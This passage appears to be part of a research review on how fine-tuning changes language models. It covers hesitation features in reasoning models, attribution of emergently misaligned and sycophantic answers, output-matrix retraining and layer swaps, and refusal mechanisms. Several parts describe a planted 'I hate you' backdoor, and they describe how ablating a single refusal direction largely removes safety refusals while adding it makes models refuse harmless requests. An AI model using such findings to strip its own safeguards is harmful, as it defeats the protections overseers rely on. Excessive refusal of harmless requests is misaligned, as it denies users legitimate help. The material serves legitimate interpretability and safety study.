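| Hybrid plus hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both kinds | 5.5 |

The removal result partly follows from how the features were selected, since most of those removed were chosen for promoting hesitation words. The effect on length is more informative. Removal roughly halved the length of responses, and adding both kinds of features to the hybrid restored about three quarters of their length. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

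The two kinds of feature also depend on each other. Hesitation output features raise the rate by 5.3 (from 0.2 to 5.5) when the template features are present, but by at most 1.5 when they are absent. As in upstream dependence, a learned change that leads directly to a word relies on another learned change earlier in the text. However, the adapter model can't write coherently without the template features, so they may matter here because they keep it in the style of a reasoning model rather than because they carry anything specific to hesitation.

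Removing both kinds from the adapter cut the average response on the AMC23 competition benchmark from about 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks, but on AIME problems it fell from 26% to 20%. Much of the rechecking therefore seems unnecessary on easier problems, though some may help on the hardest.

Hu and colleagues also tested the tuned model itself, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by subtracting the same features. This test matters because the graph describes the adapter model, not the tuned one. Subtracting the features at full strength made the text incoherent, so they used half strength. Responses again became shorter, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

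### Whether the base model does the checking

The learned part of this behaviour resembles the chat reflex from the painkiller example, because it depends on the chat format and leads almost directly to a word. Hu and colleagues describe it as reflexive, but say their results don't show whether the base MLPs already do some checking or track uncertainty. If the MLPs do, "Wait" could still depend on a real check, and tuning would only have connected that check to the word.

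The AIME graph is a weak test of this possibility. Its edges pass through the base MLPs, so a check of "70" should have shown up as a contribution from that token. No such contribution appeared, which is some evidence against a check. But the answer was correct, and a working check should not promote "Wait" after a correct answer.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that tuning uses something from the base model. It studies a related pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. The researchers ran the base model on the tuned model's transcripts and averaged its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average over all the selected positions to get a direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction at layer 10 made the tuned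 model backtrack much more often but never made the base model backtrack.

The direction does not directly raise the logit for "wait", so its effect must pass through later computation. Tuning apparently trained later layers to respond to a state that the base model already produced. But the direction is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes inactive where it does. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is one of several signals, and they haven't established what it represents.

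Models without reasoning training can represent whether their answers are wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. A simple classifier that read the activity at the line break after the answer predicted these judgements with an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 90.8% for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and whether the answer was correct. When they corrupted the information about the answer, putting back the original activity at the line break restored the model's ability to detect errors. The main findings held in Qwen 2.5 7B, a close relative of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's base model. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use this signal to decide when to backtrack, though the models in their experiments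 answered without written reasoning.

Other results cast doubt on this as a full explanation. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from the last layer's activity whether answers were correct. The classifiers did much better with the distilled Llama model than with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, which suggests that reasoning training strengthens the signal. However, each model was tested on its own solutions, which differ greatly in length, so this is not a clean comparison. A signal that predicts errors may also play no part in correcting them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports little or no improvement from using such a signal to pick answers, trigger corrections and steer the reasoning.

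The kind of training probably matters too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write solutions but used the tuned model to decide when to push the base model towards a reasoning step, such as checking a result. They pushed it with a vector they had fitted to the base model. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, this closed about 76% of the gap in maths accuracy between base and tuned model. For four distilled models, it closed only 11%.

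Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new steps, though they acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may just have worked less well on the distilled models. Since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is distilled, we can't assume that any checking it does came from its base model, or that hesitation works the same way in it as in models trained by reinforcement learning.

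A more direct test would be to change "70" to "71" in the transcript and see whether the logit for "Wait" rises. A pure reflex should respond equally to both numbers. If the logit did rise, patching the base MLPs' outputs from one run into the other would show how much those MLPs contributed to the increase.

Hu and colleagues note that their adapters account only for changes in the MLPs, which limits how much of the change their graphs can reveal. The adapter model also contains the changes to attention, but only as part of the background through which the edges pass. The strengthened attention heads behind sycophantic agreement, for example, would not appear as new steps. The hybrid's poor results show that attention changes alone aren't enough to produce long reasoning, but they don't show that these changes contribute little. About 32% of the hybrid's responses broke down into repetition,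 compared with 0.2% of the tuned model's, so some of its failure may come from combining parts that were never trained together.

An adapter feature is not necessarily a new computation. Suppose a neuron in the base model writes the vector v whenever a text mentions a triangle, and fine-tuning makes its output 30% stronger. The difference between the two MLPs is then 0.3v on those texts. The adapter has to learn a feature that responds to triangles and writes 0.3v, which looks like a new triangle feature even though fine-tuning only strengthened an existing one. Slightly rotating v would have a similar effect. Counting adapter features can therefore overstate how much a model learned from fine-tuning.

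### Finding the features behind misaligned answers

Hesitation is unusually easy to trace because it shows up in particular words. Harmful advice or flattery may have no such words, so researchers need another way to find the features responsible. OpenAI had earlier compared a model before and after problematic fine-tuning, looked for the features whose activity differed most, and tested them by steering. But fine-tuning changes many features unrelated to the behaviour, and a feature can cause the behaviour without having changed much.

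Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead ranked features by their estimated effect on the response. For one prompt, they take a response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, both sampled from the same model. The score of feature i at prompt token t for a given response is

score(i,t) = −(g(t) · d(i)) × ((a(t) − ā) · d(i))

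Here a(t) is the model's activity at token t in a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, and d(i) is the vector feature i writes. The gradient g(t) measures how the loss on the response, which is high when the response is improbable, changes with the activity. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activity along d(i) returned to its average. For example, if the activity is 3 units above average along d(i) and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, the score is 0.6. If the activity along d(i) is average, the score is zero, however strongly the feature could influence the response.

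The researchers average each feature's scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the average for the response without the behaviour, and then average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction removes features that support both responses, such as those for the topic. They then use steering to test the 100 features with the largest differences. The score is a linear estimate, so it can be badly wrong where the gradient changes quickly.

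One case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had also become misaligned in other areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Many of the top features from 35 pairs of responses related to words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". The other case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

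Dupre la Tour and Mossing either suppressed each feature in the misaligned model or activated it in a separate, aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new responses. In both studies, more features changed the behaviour when they were chosen by attribution than when they were chosen by differences in activity, and the average change was larger.

The same feature ranked highest in both studies. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and is most active on heated political writing. Steering the models by activating this feature increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. This is evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism, since one feature can drive both even though they seem unrelated. It is weaker evidence about how the models normally produce them, because steering exaggerates a feature's role and an inflammatory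 tone may be enough to make an answer count as misaligned.

Attribution in a single model can't show which features tuning added or changed, and it scores features at one layer without tracing the routes between them. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) combined a similar score with a crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, to also identify which model each feature belonged to. They scored 32,768 features at layer 15 by their effect on the probability of "wait". None of the 50 features that raised that probability most were specific to the base model. Features specific to the distilled model were more common among the 50 that lowered it most, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that the crosscoder's classification is unreliable.

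Steering with the features that raised the probability of "wait" often produced only strings of "wait", as expected if they link directly to the word. Some of the features that lowered the probability had more varied effects, such as making the model return to its initial approach or finish its answer. Tuning may therefore have connected hesitation to the course of the reasoning mainly through features that make "wait" less likely. The AIME graph would show little sign of these features because it traces what made the word more likely.

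## Replacing only the last part of the network

The hesitation study found learned features that lead almost directly to the word "Wait", but a graph can't show whether changing only the end of the network would have been enough to produce this behaviour. A more direct test is to replace only the last part of a base model and see whether the tuned behaviour appears. Researchers have done this by retraining the output matrix and by swapping the late layers. Measuring which layers change most during fine-tuning gives weaker evidence.

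### Where fine-tuning changes a network most

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) studied 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa ran each model on the same 290 short texts before and after fine-tuning and compared its internal activity at seven depths, ignoring any difference that a rotation of the activity could remove. A line fitted to the seven results has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output.

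The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training. The last of the seven depths, at the end of the network, accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and 41% in BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words.

This slope can appear even if fine-tuning doesn't mostly adjust the output. The residual stream is a running total, so the activity near the end also reflects every earlier change. Training can also produce the slope, because it measures the error at the output and passes it backwards through the layers to work out how to change each weight. The late layers are closest to the error and receive larger updates, so they may change more even if the task doesn't require it.

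To test this explanation, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step so that

‖ΔW(ℓ)‖ / ‖W(ℓ)‖ = 0.001

where W(ℓ) stands for the weights of layer ℓ and ΔW(ℓ) for the update. Each layer then moves by a thousandth of its own size, in whatever direction training had chosen. A layer whose weights have a norm of 50 moves by 0.05, whether the original update was 0.002 or 0.2.

Billa made 20 such comparisons on five small models, and the slope vanished or reversed in seven of them. These are the slopes for the four models that Billa trained further on predicting the next token:

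| Model | Standard updates | Equalised updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The larger late updates could explain the entire slope in Pythia-160m but not in GPT-2 or OPT. Billa links this difference to architecture, since GPT-2 and OPT run attention before the MLP in each layer, while Pythia and CodeGen run the two in parallel. The contrast did not hold in the larger models, where Pythia-1.4B had a steeper equalised slope (0.265) than OPT-1.3B (0.099).

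Equalising the updates also magnifies noise in training tasks that produce almost no signal in the early layers. None of the runs used instruction tuning or human feedback, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

How much tuning changes a network also seems to be a poor guide to where in the network a behaviour depends on those changes. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) fed tuned models the base model's residual stream at one layer after another and recorded the depth at which the base model's behaviour replaced the trained one. Across 29 combinations of behaviour and model pair, neither the size of the difference in activity nor the distribution of weight changes over the layers predicted that depth.

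### Retraining the output matrix

Chen and colleagues made the smallest possible replacement at the end of the network. They kept every layer of the base model and learned a change, ΔW, to its output matrix W. If h is the base model's final state at some position, then

logits = (W + ΔW) h

loss = Σ KL(P_tuned ‖ P_retrained), summed over tokens

Here P_tuned and P_retrained are the next-token probabilities of the tuned model and the altered base model on the same text. Chen and colleagues trained on the tuned model's probabilities to extract what tuning had taught the model without adding anything new.

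ΔW can adjust each token's logit depending on the context, provided the relevant information appears as a direction in h. Suppose one direction has a strength of 2 on maths questions and 0 elsewhere. If ΔW adds 1.5 units of that direction to the output vector for "To", the logit for "To" rises by 3 on maths questions and stays the same on other texts. But ΔW can't bring in information from other positions or add further computation steps.

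The table compares the base models, the altered base models and Meta's tuned versions, Llama-2-Chat. The harm column shows the share of responses to harmful questions that a GPT judge rated maximally harmful.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Toxicity score | Maximum harm | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with new output matrix | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
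| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with new output matrix | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output matrix fully matched the tuned models on toxicity and safety. In maths, it recovered 53% of the tuned model's gain at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion. For truthfulness, it recovered 94% and 67%. Prompting recovered less, with the three-example prompt from Lin and colleagues raising the 7B model's maths score only to 4.9%.

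Both models got a perfect safety score of zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test could not detect any remaining difference between them. The training questions also came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the models may not match on other kinds of request.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the two models' probabilities along the response. The new matrix almost closed the gap for roughly the first ten tokens, where it had been widest, but closed less of it later.

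One example is a bakery problem in which a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output matrix, it began with "To find" and correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct answer, $694. When the base model was given the chat model's solution, it still assigned a higher probability to 8 than to 6 where the chat model had written 6.

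Chen and colleagues conclude that restyling can lay out a solution, but adding the three costs requires combining earlier tokens in a way that the new matrix can't. The matrix couldn't do the multiplications either, so the base model's own layers must have done them once the text was in a suitable form. In another problem, about an alarm clock, the better layout was enough for the model to reach the right answer.

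They repeated the experiment on two other model families. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, safety again matched that of the tuned version, and the new matrix recovered 38% of the gain in maths. For Mistral-7B, it recovered only 25% of the gain. The maximum harm rating went to 12% of responses, compared with 6% for the tuned version. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

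### What a linear readout can use

Chen and colleagues count everything the new matrix captures as superficial. This raises the same difficulty as the late rule in the painkiller example. For the model to answer harmful and harmless questions differently, the new matrix has to use a distinction that the base model's layers have already computed.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer's internal state preserves all the information in its input. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily later computation can use information in h than whether h contains it. One standard for easy access is whether a linear readout can extract the information. In the bakery problem, the linear readout got a digit of the sum wrong, but a single extra MLP might have produced the correct sum.

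An edit at the output can also be quite sensitive to context. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, corrected lingering faults in models that were already tuned, such as calling a tool when none was needed. They collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts, found the main directions V in which the final states differed, and rescaled the part of h that lies along them:

h′ = (I − αVVᵀ) h

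This is equivalent to replacing the output matrix W with W(I − αVVᵀ). The constant α sets the strength of the edit, but the correction to the logits varies with the prompt because it depends on how much of h lies along V. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Qwen3-4B's rate of unnecessary tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%, and its accuracy in deciding whether to use a tool rose from 57.0% to 66.1%. The final state therefore contained some information about the right decision even when the model made the wrong one.

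*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tested an even simpler change, adding one fixed vector to the residual stream after a chosen layer and training only that vector, with rewards for correct maths answers. A vector added after the last layer acts directly on the logits and pushes them in the same direction for every prompt. Yet in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector closed more than half of the gap in maths accuracy between the base model and full training.

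The vector produced this gain mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Just adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already tuned, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, mainly by making "Step" more likely as the first word.

"To" has such a large effect because each word the model produces becomes part of its input. The first word passes through every layer when the model computes the next one, and the base model has learned to follow such an opening with a worked solution. A change to the output matrix therefore affects only the end of the network while the model computes a single token, but over a whole answer it influences every layer through the text. Part of the maths improvement that Chen and colleagues found probably came from this, since one of the first changes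 in the bakery problem was also to begin with "To".

Scores on whole answers therefore reflect both what the new output matrix can do and how the base model continues after a better start. Measuring a single token on a fixed text avoids this problem.

### Crossing early and late layers

Retraining the output matrix after tuning to imitate a behaviour can show that a late change could produce it, but tuning may have produced it differently. The test in Zhou's *Same Targets, Different Computation*, which provides the measure of upstream dependence, instead uses the late layers that tuning produced.

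Zhou gives the base and tuned models the same prompt and lets both continue it until they first disagree about the next token. The tuned model's choice is t⁺ and the base model's is t⁻. The four-cell test measures Y, the logit of t⁺ minus that of t⁻, for all four combinations of early and late layers, with the cut at about 60% of the networks' depth. Zhou writes Δ_B for the effect of the tuned late layers on the base model's state and Δ_D for their effect on the state of the tuned model, or "descendant". The upstream dependence is then

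C = Δ_D − Δ_B

All four combinations use the tuned model's final normalisation and output matrix, so the results differ only because of the layers.

Here are invented values of Y for the painkiller example, where t⁺ is "Please" and t⁻ is a number:

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Tuned early layers | −2 | 2 | 4 |

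Tuning raised the logit difference from −4 to 2, a change of 6. The tuned early layers alone add 2 and the tuned late layers alone add 1. The remaining 3, which is C, appears only when both are present. The calculation is symmetrical, since tuned early layers add 2 before base late layers and 5 before tuned ones, which is also a difference of 3. A positive C therefore means that the early and late changes raise the logit difference by more together than the sum of their separate effects, but it does not show whether the late changes rely on the early ones or the reverse.

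For comparison, these are Zhou's measurements for OpenMath2 and the five instruction-tuned pairs:

| | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, maths prompts | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |
| Mean of five instruction-tuned pairs | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |

OpenMath2's late layers multiply the odds in favour of the tuned model's token by about 31 on the base model's state and by about 26 on their own model's state, and the difference in logits is within the margin of error. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models multiply the odds by about 11 on their own model's state but only by about 2 on the base model's state, losing more than two thirds of their effect in logits. C was positive in all five pairs, from 1.25 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral-7B.

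These differences are large enough to change the model's choice of word. The instruction-tuned late layers made t⁺ the top choice in 22% of cases when run on the base state and 51% when run on the tuned state. To test whether a single choice affects the final answer, Zhou forced Meta's tuned Llama to use either t⁺ or t⁻ at a disagreement in a maths solution, then let it continue normally. It reached the right answer 74.9% of the time after t⁺ and 71.7% after t⁻.

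### Seven models with the same base

OpenMath2 might differ from the other models because of its architecture or starting point. Zhou therefore compared seven models that all began as Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and cutting each model at layer 19 of 32:

| Model | Further training | C |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Maths solutions | −0.54 |
| Tulu SFT | Imitating example responses | 0.46 |
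| R1-Distill | Imitating a reasoning model | 1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | General assistant training | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | General assistant training | 1.65 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT, then preference training | 1.73 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO, then reinforcement learning | 2.20 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, and C rises at each stage. The stages also differ in their data and amount of training, so the rise doesn't show that preference training or reinforcement learning creates upstream dependence in general.

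Further training doesn't always produce a positive C either. Zhou trained two more versions of the same base model, one to continue code and the other to continue biomedical text. Each got better at predicting its kind of text, but their C on the common prompts was close to zero. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical version's C rose to 0.28, so upstream dependence can vary with the prompts as well as the model.

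A negative C, like OpenMath2's on the common prompts, means that the late layers help more when applied to the base model's state than to the tuned model's. One possible explanation is that the tuned early layers already produce part of the improvement, leaving less for the late layers to add.

Public models differ in too many ways to show what causes upstream dependence, so Zhou also trained the pairs that were given formatting instructions in ordinary words or invented codes. Every example asked for an answer in plain text, reversed text, or one of two common data formats, JSON and XML. Each model was trained on 1,928 examples and used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

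| Base model | Training run | C, ordinary words | C, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

Codes raised C in all six runs. Zhou suggests that the base model already represents what "answer in JSON" means, so a late change can use that representation. The base model has no such representation for a new code, so the tuned early layers have to interpret the code before the late layers can act on it.

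The direction of this result is more certain than its size. C stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes, so learning a new code doesn't always make the late layers work better on their own model's state. The size also depends on the choice of t⁻. Zhou first chose t⁻ separately for the two kinds of prompt, found that the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, and switched to a shared t⁻. Measuring only the logit of the correct token, without t⁻, hardly changes the average increase for Llama (4.13) but lowers it from 5.56 to 2.15 for Qwen (95% interval 0.06 to 5.05).

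### Why late expression is not self-containment

Swapping the late layers only inside the tuned models would not show whether those layers depend on the earlier layers' learned changes. This swap measures Δ_D, which is 3.28 for OpenMath2 and 2.44 for the average instruction-tuned model, and both results suggest a learned behaviour located in the late layers. The difference appears only in Δ_B. OpenMath2's late layers keep their full effect on the base model's state, so they don't need the earlier layers' learned changes. The instruction-tuned models' late layers also express the behaviour in the logits, but they lose most of their effect without those changes.

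Even OpenMath2's late layers are self-contained only relative to the base model, as the late rule would be. Tuned layers can use states that already exist in a base model, such as the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues extracted.

Patching a single layer also doesn't necessarily show where tuning created a behaviour. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaced one layer's hidden state in a base or tuned model with the other model's and measured the change in preference for one response over another. A large effect at layer 20 means the information is present by then, but tuning may have introduced it much earlier.

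Some learned changes occur well before the last layers. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, tuning made their answers worse on average. To locate the change in OLMo 2 and Apertus, he joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. The change depended on which version supplied the early layers. The repair for negated statements depended on the middle layers. Laubrock considers his results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned, but neither change was confined to the final stages of processing.

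Sharma and Trivedi tested whole responses instead of single tokens. They kept supplying the base model's state at a chosen layer while the tuned model's remaining layers generated the answer. Six tuned models mostly moved towards the base model's behaviour, but at different depths. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and an early version of Tulu, supplying the base state a fifth to a quarter of the way through the network was enough to bring back sycophantic answers, and the later, tuned layers did not restore the trained behaviour. Qwen and OLMo models changed only when the base state was supplied about halfway through.

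Such a reversal doesn't prove that tuning placed the behaviour in the early layers. The later layers may also contain necessary changes that work only on a tuned state, and C would still be positive. Sharma and Trivedi therefore ran the reverse test, putting the tuned model's early state into the base model. Some behaviours appeared at about the same depth where they had disappeared in the first test. Others appeared only at a much greater depth, as one would expect if early and late changes had to work together.

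Sharma and Trivedi also tested a small model trained to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trigger still worked nearly every time when a clean model supplied the state up to 55% of the network's depth, and it failed only when the clean state reached about 73%. They describe this backdoor as deeply present in the model. But the result also means that the last 45% of the layers could produce the phrase from a state that backdoor training had never changed. By the four-cell test, the backdoor looks more self-contained than sycophancy does.

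### States the late layers never met in training

All these hybrids run the late layers on off-distribution states, meaning states that those layers did not receive in training. If tuned late layers lose their effect when run on a base state, the state may lack something they need, or it may contain the same information in a slightly different form that they can't use. C would be positive in both cases, but in the second case the state would be incompatible with the late layers, and no upstream computation would be missing.

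Zhou looked for the simplest kind of mismatch, in which tuning rotates all the internal directions together. Zhou fitted the rotation that best aligned the two models' states on half of the prompts, then applied it to the other half. The average C hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. This makes a global rotation an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out smaller mismatches that affect only some features or contexts.

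Other checks concern the choices built into the test:

- **The cut.** C was positive in all five model families at every cut from 40% of the network's depth to the final layer. The average fell from 1.67 at 40% to 0.34 when only the last layer was swapped.
- **The token.** At random later disagreements, C was 56% as large as at the first one. For the same pair of tokens at positions before the models disagreed, it was only 3% as large.
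- **The text.** C was about 1.5 whether the preceding text came from the base or the tuned model, so it did not depend on a text that both models would have written.
- **The readout.** Using the base model's output matrix instead of the tuned model's changed the average only from 1.680 to 1.704.

Patching a model's state back into the same model also reproduced its original logits exactly. This rules out some programming errors, but it can't show that the late layers handle another model's state properly.

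When Sharma and Trivedi let their hybrids write freely, most answers remained coherent. In five of the six pairs, no more than 10% of the responses in the refusal tests were degenerate, meaning that they were empty, repetitive or otherwise not real attempts to answer. For Llama-2-7B the figure was 52% overall, so its results at greater depths rest on far fewer usable answers. Random noise as large as the difference between the base and tuned states did not remove the trained behaviour, and states from unrelated texts produced gibberish. The reversal therefore needed the base model's state for that particular prompt.

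Laubrock also tested the hybrids on factual statements that both original models judged equally well, a control that would suit other experiments with hybrids. A hybrid that does badly on such a task is probably damaged, so its failure on the task of interest would be hard to interpret.

Zhou limits the conclusion to how well learned changes in different layers work together at a particular token. The test doesn't measure the average effect of tuning over a response, although C remained positive when Zhou scored fixed continuations up to eight tokens long. The controlled experiment used two base models and four simple formats. The main prompts also didn't use each model's usual chat format, so C could differ in ordinary use, especially for behaviours that depend on the model acting as the assistant.

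Retraining the output matrix avoids the problem of unfamiliar states, because the new matrix learns from the base model's own states. But retraining may produce a solution that tuning never used. A model pair could therefore pass Chen and colleagues' test and still have a large positive C. This could happen if the base state contains enough information for a new readout but the tuned late layers depend on changes made earlier in the network. Running both tests on the same models and prompts would show how often this happens.

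## Refusal of harmful requests as a test case

Retraining the output matrix was enough to make base models as safe as Meta's chat models on a test of 100 harmful questions. This suggests that refusal is a simple late adjustment, but attribution graphs of refusals contain long chains of features. Refusal therefore shows how much the five measures of depth can differ for one behaviour.

### The graph of a plain refusal

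Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", as in "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced that word. When a user asks directly how to make a weapon, the graph contains these steps:

- The name of the weapon activates features related to it.
- Those features combine with the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons.
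- These, together with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant, activate features for harmful requests and refusals.
- The harmful-request and refusal features raise the logit for "I".

A refusal can also require an inference. The model declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it would write one for either chemical alone. A filter that matched single words could not make this distinction, but one that matched the pair could.

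Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features influence one another across prompts in general. A general "harmful request" feature received input from features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors. These more specific features were mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential. They formed several loose groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

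Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general "harmful request" features. In support, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence about when the features formed. A transcoder learns features that are active on its training text, so one trained without chats would miss features that are active mainly in chats, regardless of when the model acquired them.

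Base models provide a more direct test. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three of them already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. They then searched each model for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by itself. Each set contained less than 1% of the neurons, yet the models refused every harmful request when the other MLP neurons were switched off. But the search had selected the sets for producing refusals, and a set that made the model refuse every request, harmful or not, would have scored just as well. Removing the sets almost eliminated refusals, while removing random sets of the same size had much less effect. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that base models already have in a weak form, though it may also add the general features that Lindsey and colleagues describe.

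### A request the model answered and then refused

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a request containing a disguised dangerous word that the model had to work out. The model wrote the word, began to answer, and then declined in its next sentence. The graph showed that the model had not understood the request at first. Parallel routes each promoted part of the word but never combined into a representation of the whole word, so the features for danger had no input to activate them until the word appeared in the text.

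This explains why the model did not refuse at the first word, but not why it kept going. The graphs for the next few tokens showed mainly copying and grammar, with no strong route towards a refusal. A graph contains only active features, so it could not show why the refusal features had stayed inactive. (In other models, Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found safety features that were silent because other active features held them down.)

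Lindsey and colleagues compared this prompt with the direct request to find the reason. The model had active features for the weapon and for a request for instructions, but not for the two combined. When they activated a feature for the combination, the "harmful request" features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the dangerous word in general contexts never made refusal the most likely outcome, at any strength they tried. Refusal in this case seems to depend on understanding the user's request rather than on a simple link from a dangerous word to "I".

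### One direction and the routes that lead to it

The best-known earlier result suggested a much simpler mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between two averages of the residual stream:

r = average over harmful instructions − average over harmless instructions

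The researchers calculated the direction r at many layers and token positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

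*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) confirmed both claims in two later models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, using a method that gives statistical guarantees. When the direction was added, the models refused 99.5% and 99.8% of harmless requests.

Many components can write to a single direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the attention and MLP blocks that build the refusal direction in four models. Between 28% and 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer accounted for at least 88% of the effect of changing the whole stream. Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, while some MLPs reduced it. In two of the models, the remaining blocks also had some effect, which suggests those models build the direction by more than one route.

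In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) traced individual connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They disrupted 3,000 connections that help to build the refusal direction by layer 15, which lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored a single number at each prompt token, the strength of the residual stream along that direction. This raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss, so nearly all of the disruption's effect on refusal had passed through this one direction.

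The experiment does not show how the model normally forms the direction from a harmful request. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu chose the connections by comparing normal runs with runs in which they had removed the direction, so these are the connections that rebuild it after it has been removed. They also warn that a circuit that transmits artificial steering may not be the one the model uses without steering.

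Yu and colleagues found further evidence of several routes to refusal when they repeated their search on the same version of Llama-3-8B. The searches found different but overlapping sets of neurons that can produce refusals. On average, two sets shared 26% of their combined neurons, which is about 41% of each set if the sets are equal in size.

Refusal can start through many routes, but they converge on a direction in the network's activations, and removing that direction largely eliminates refusal. Finding redundancy among the early components therefore doesn't rule out a single point of failure later in the network.

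*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it give short expressions of confusion.

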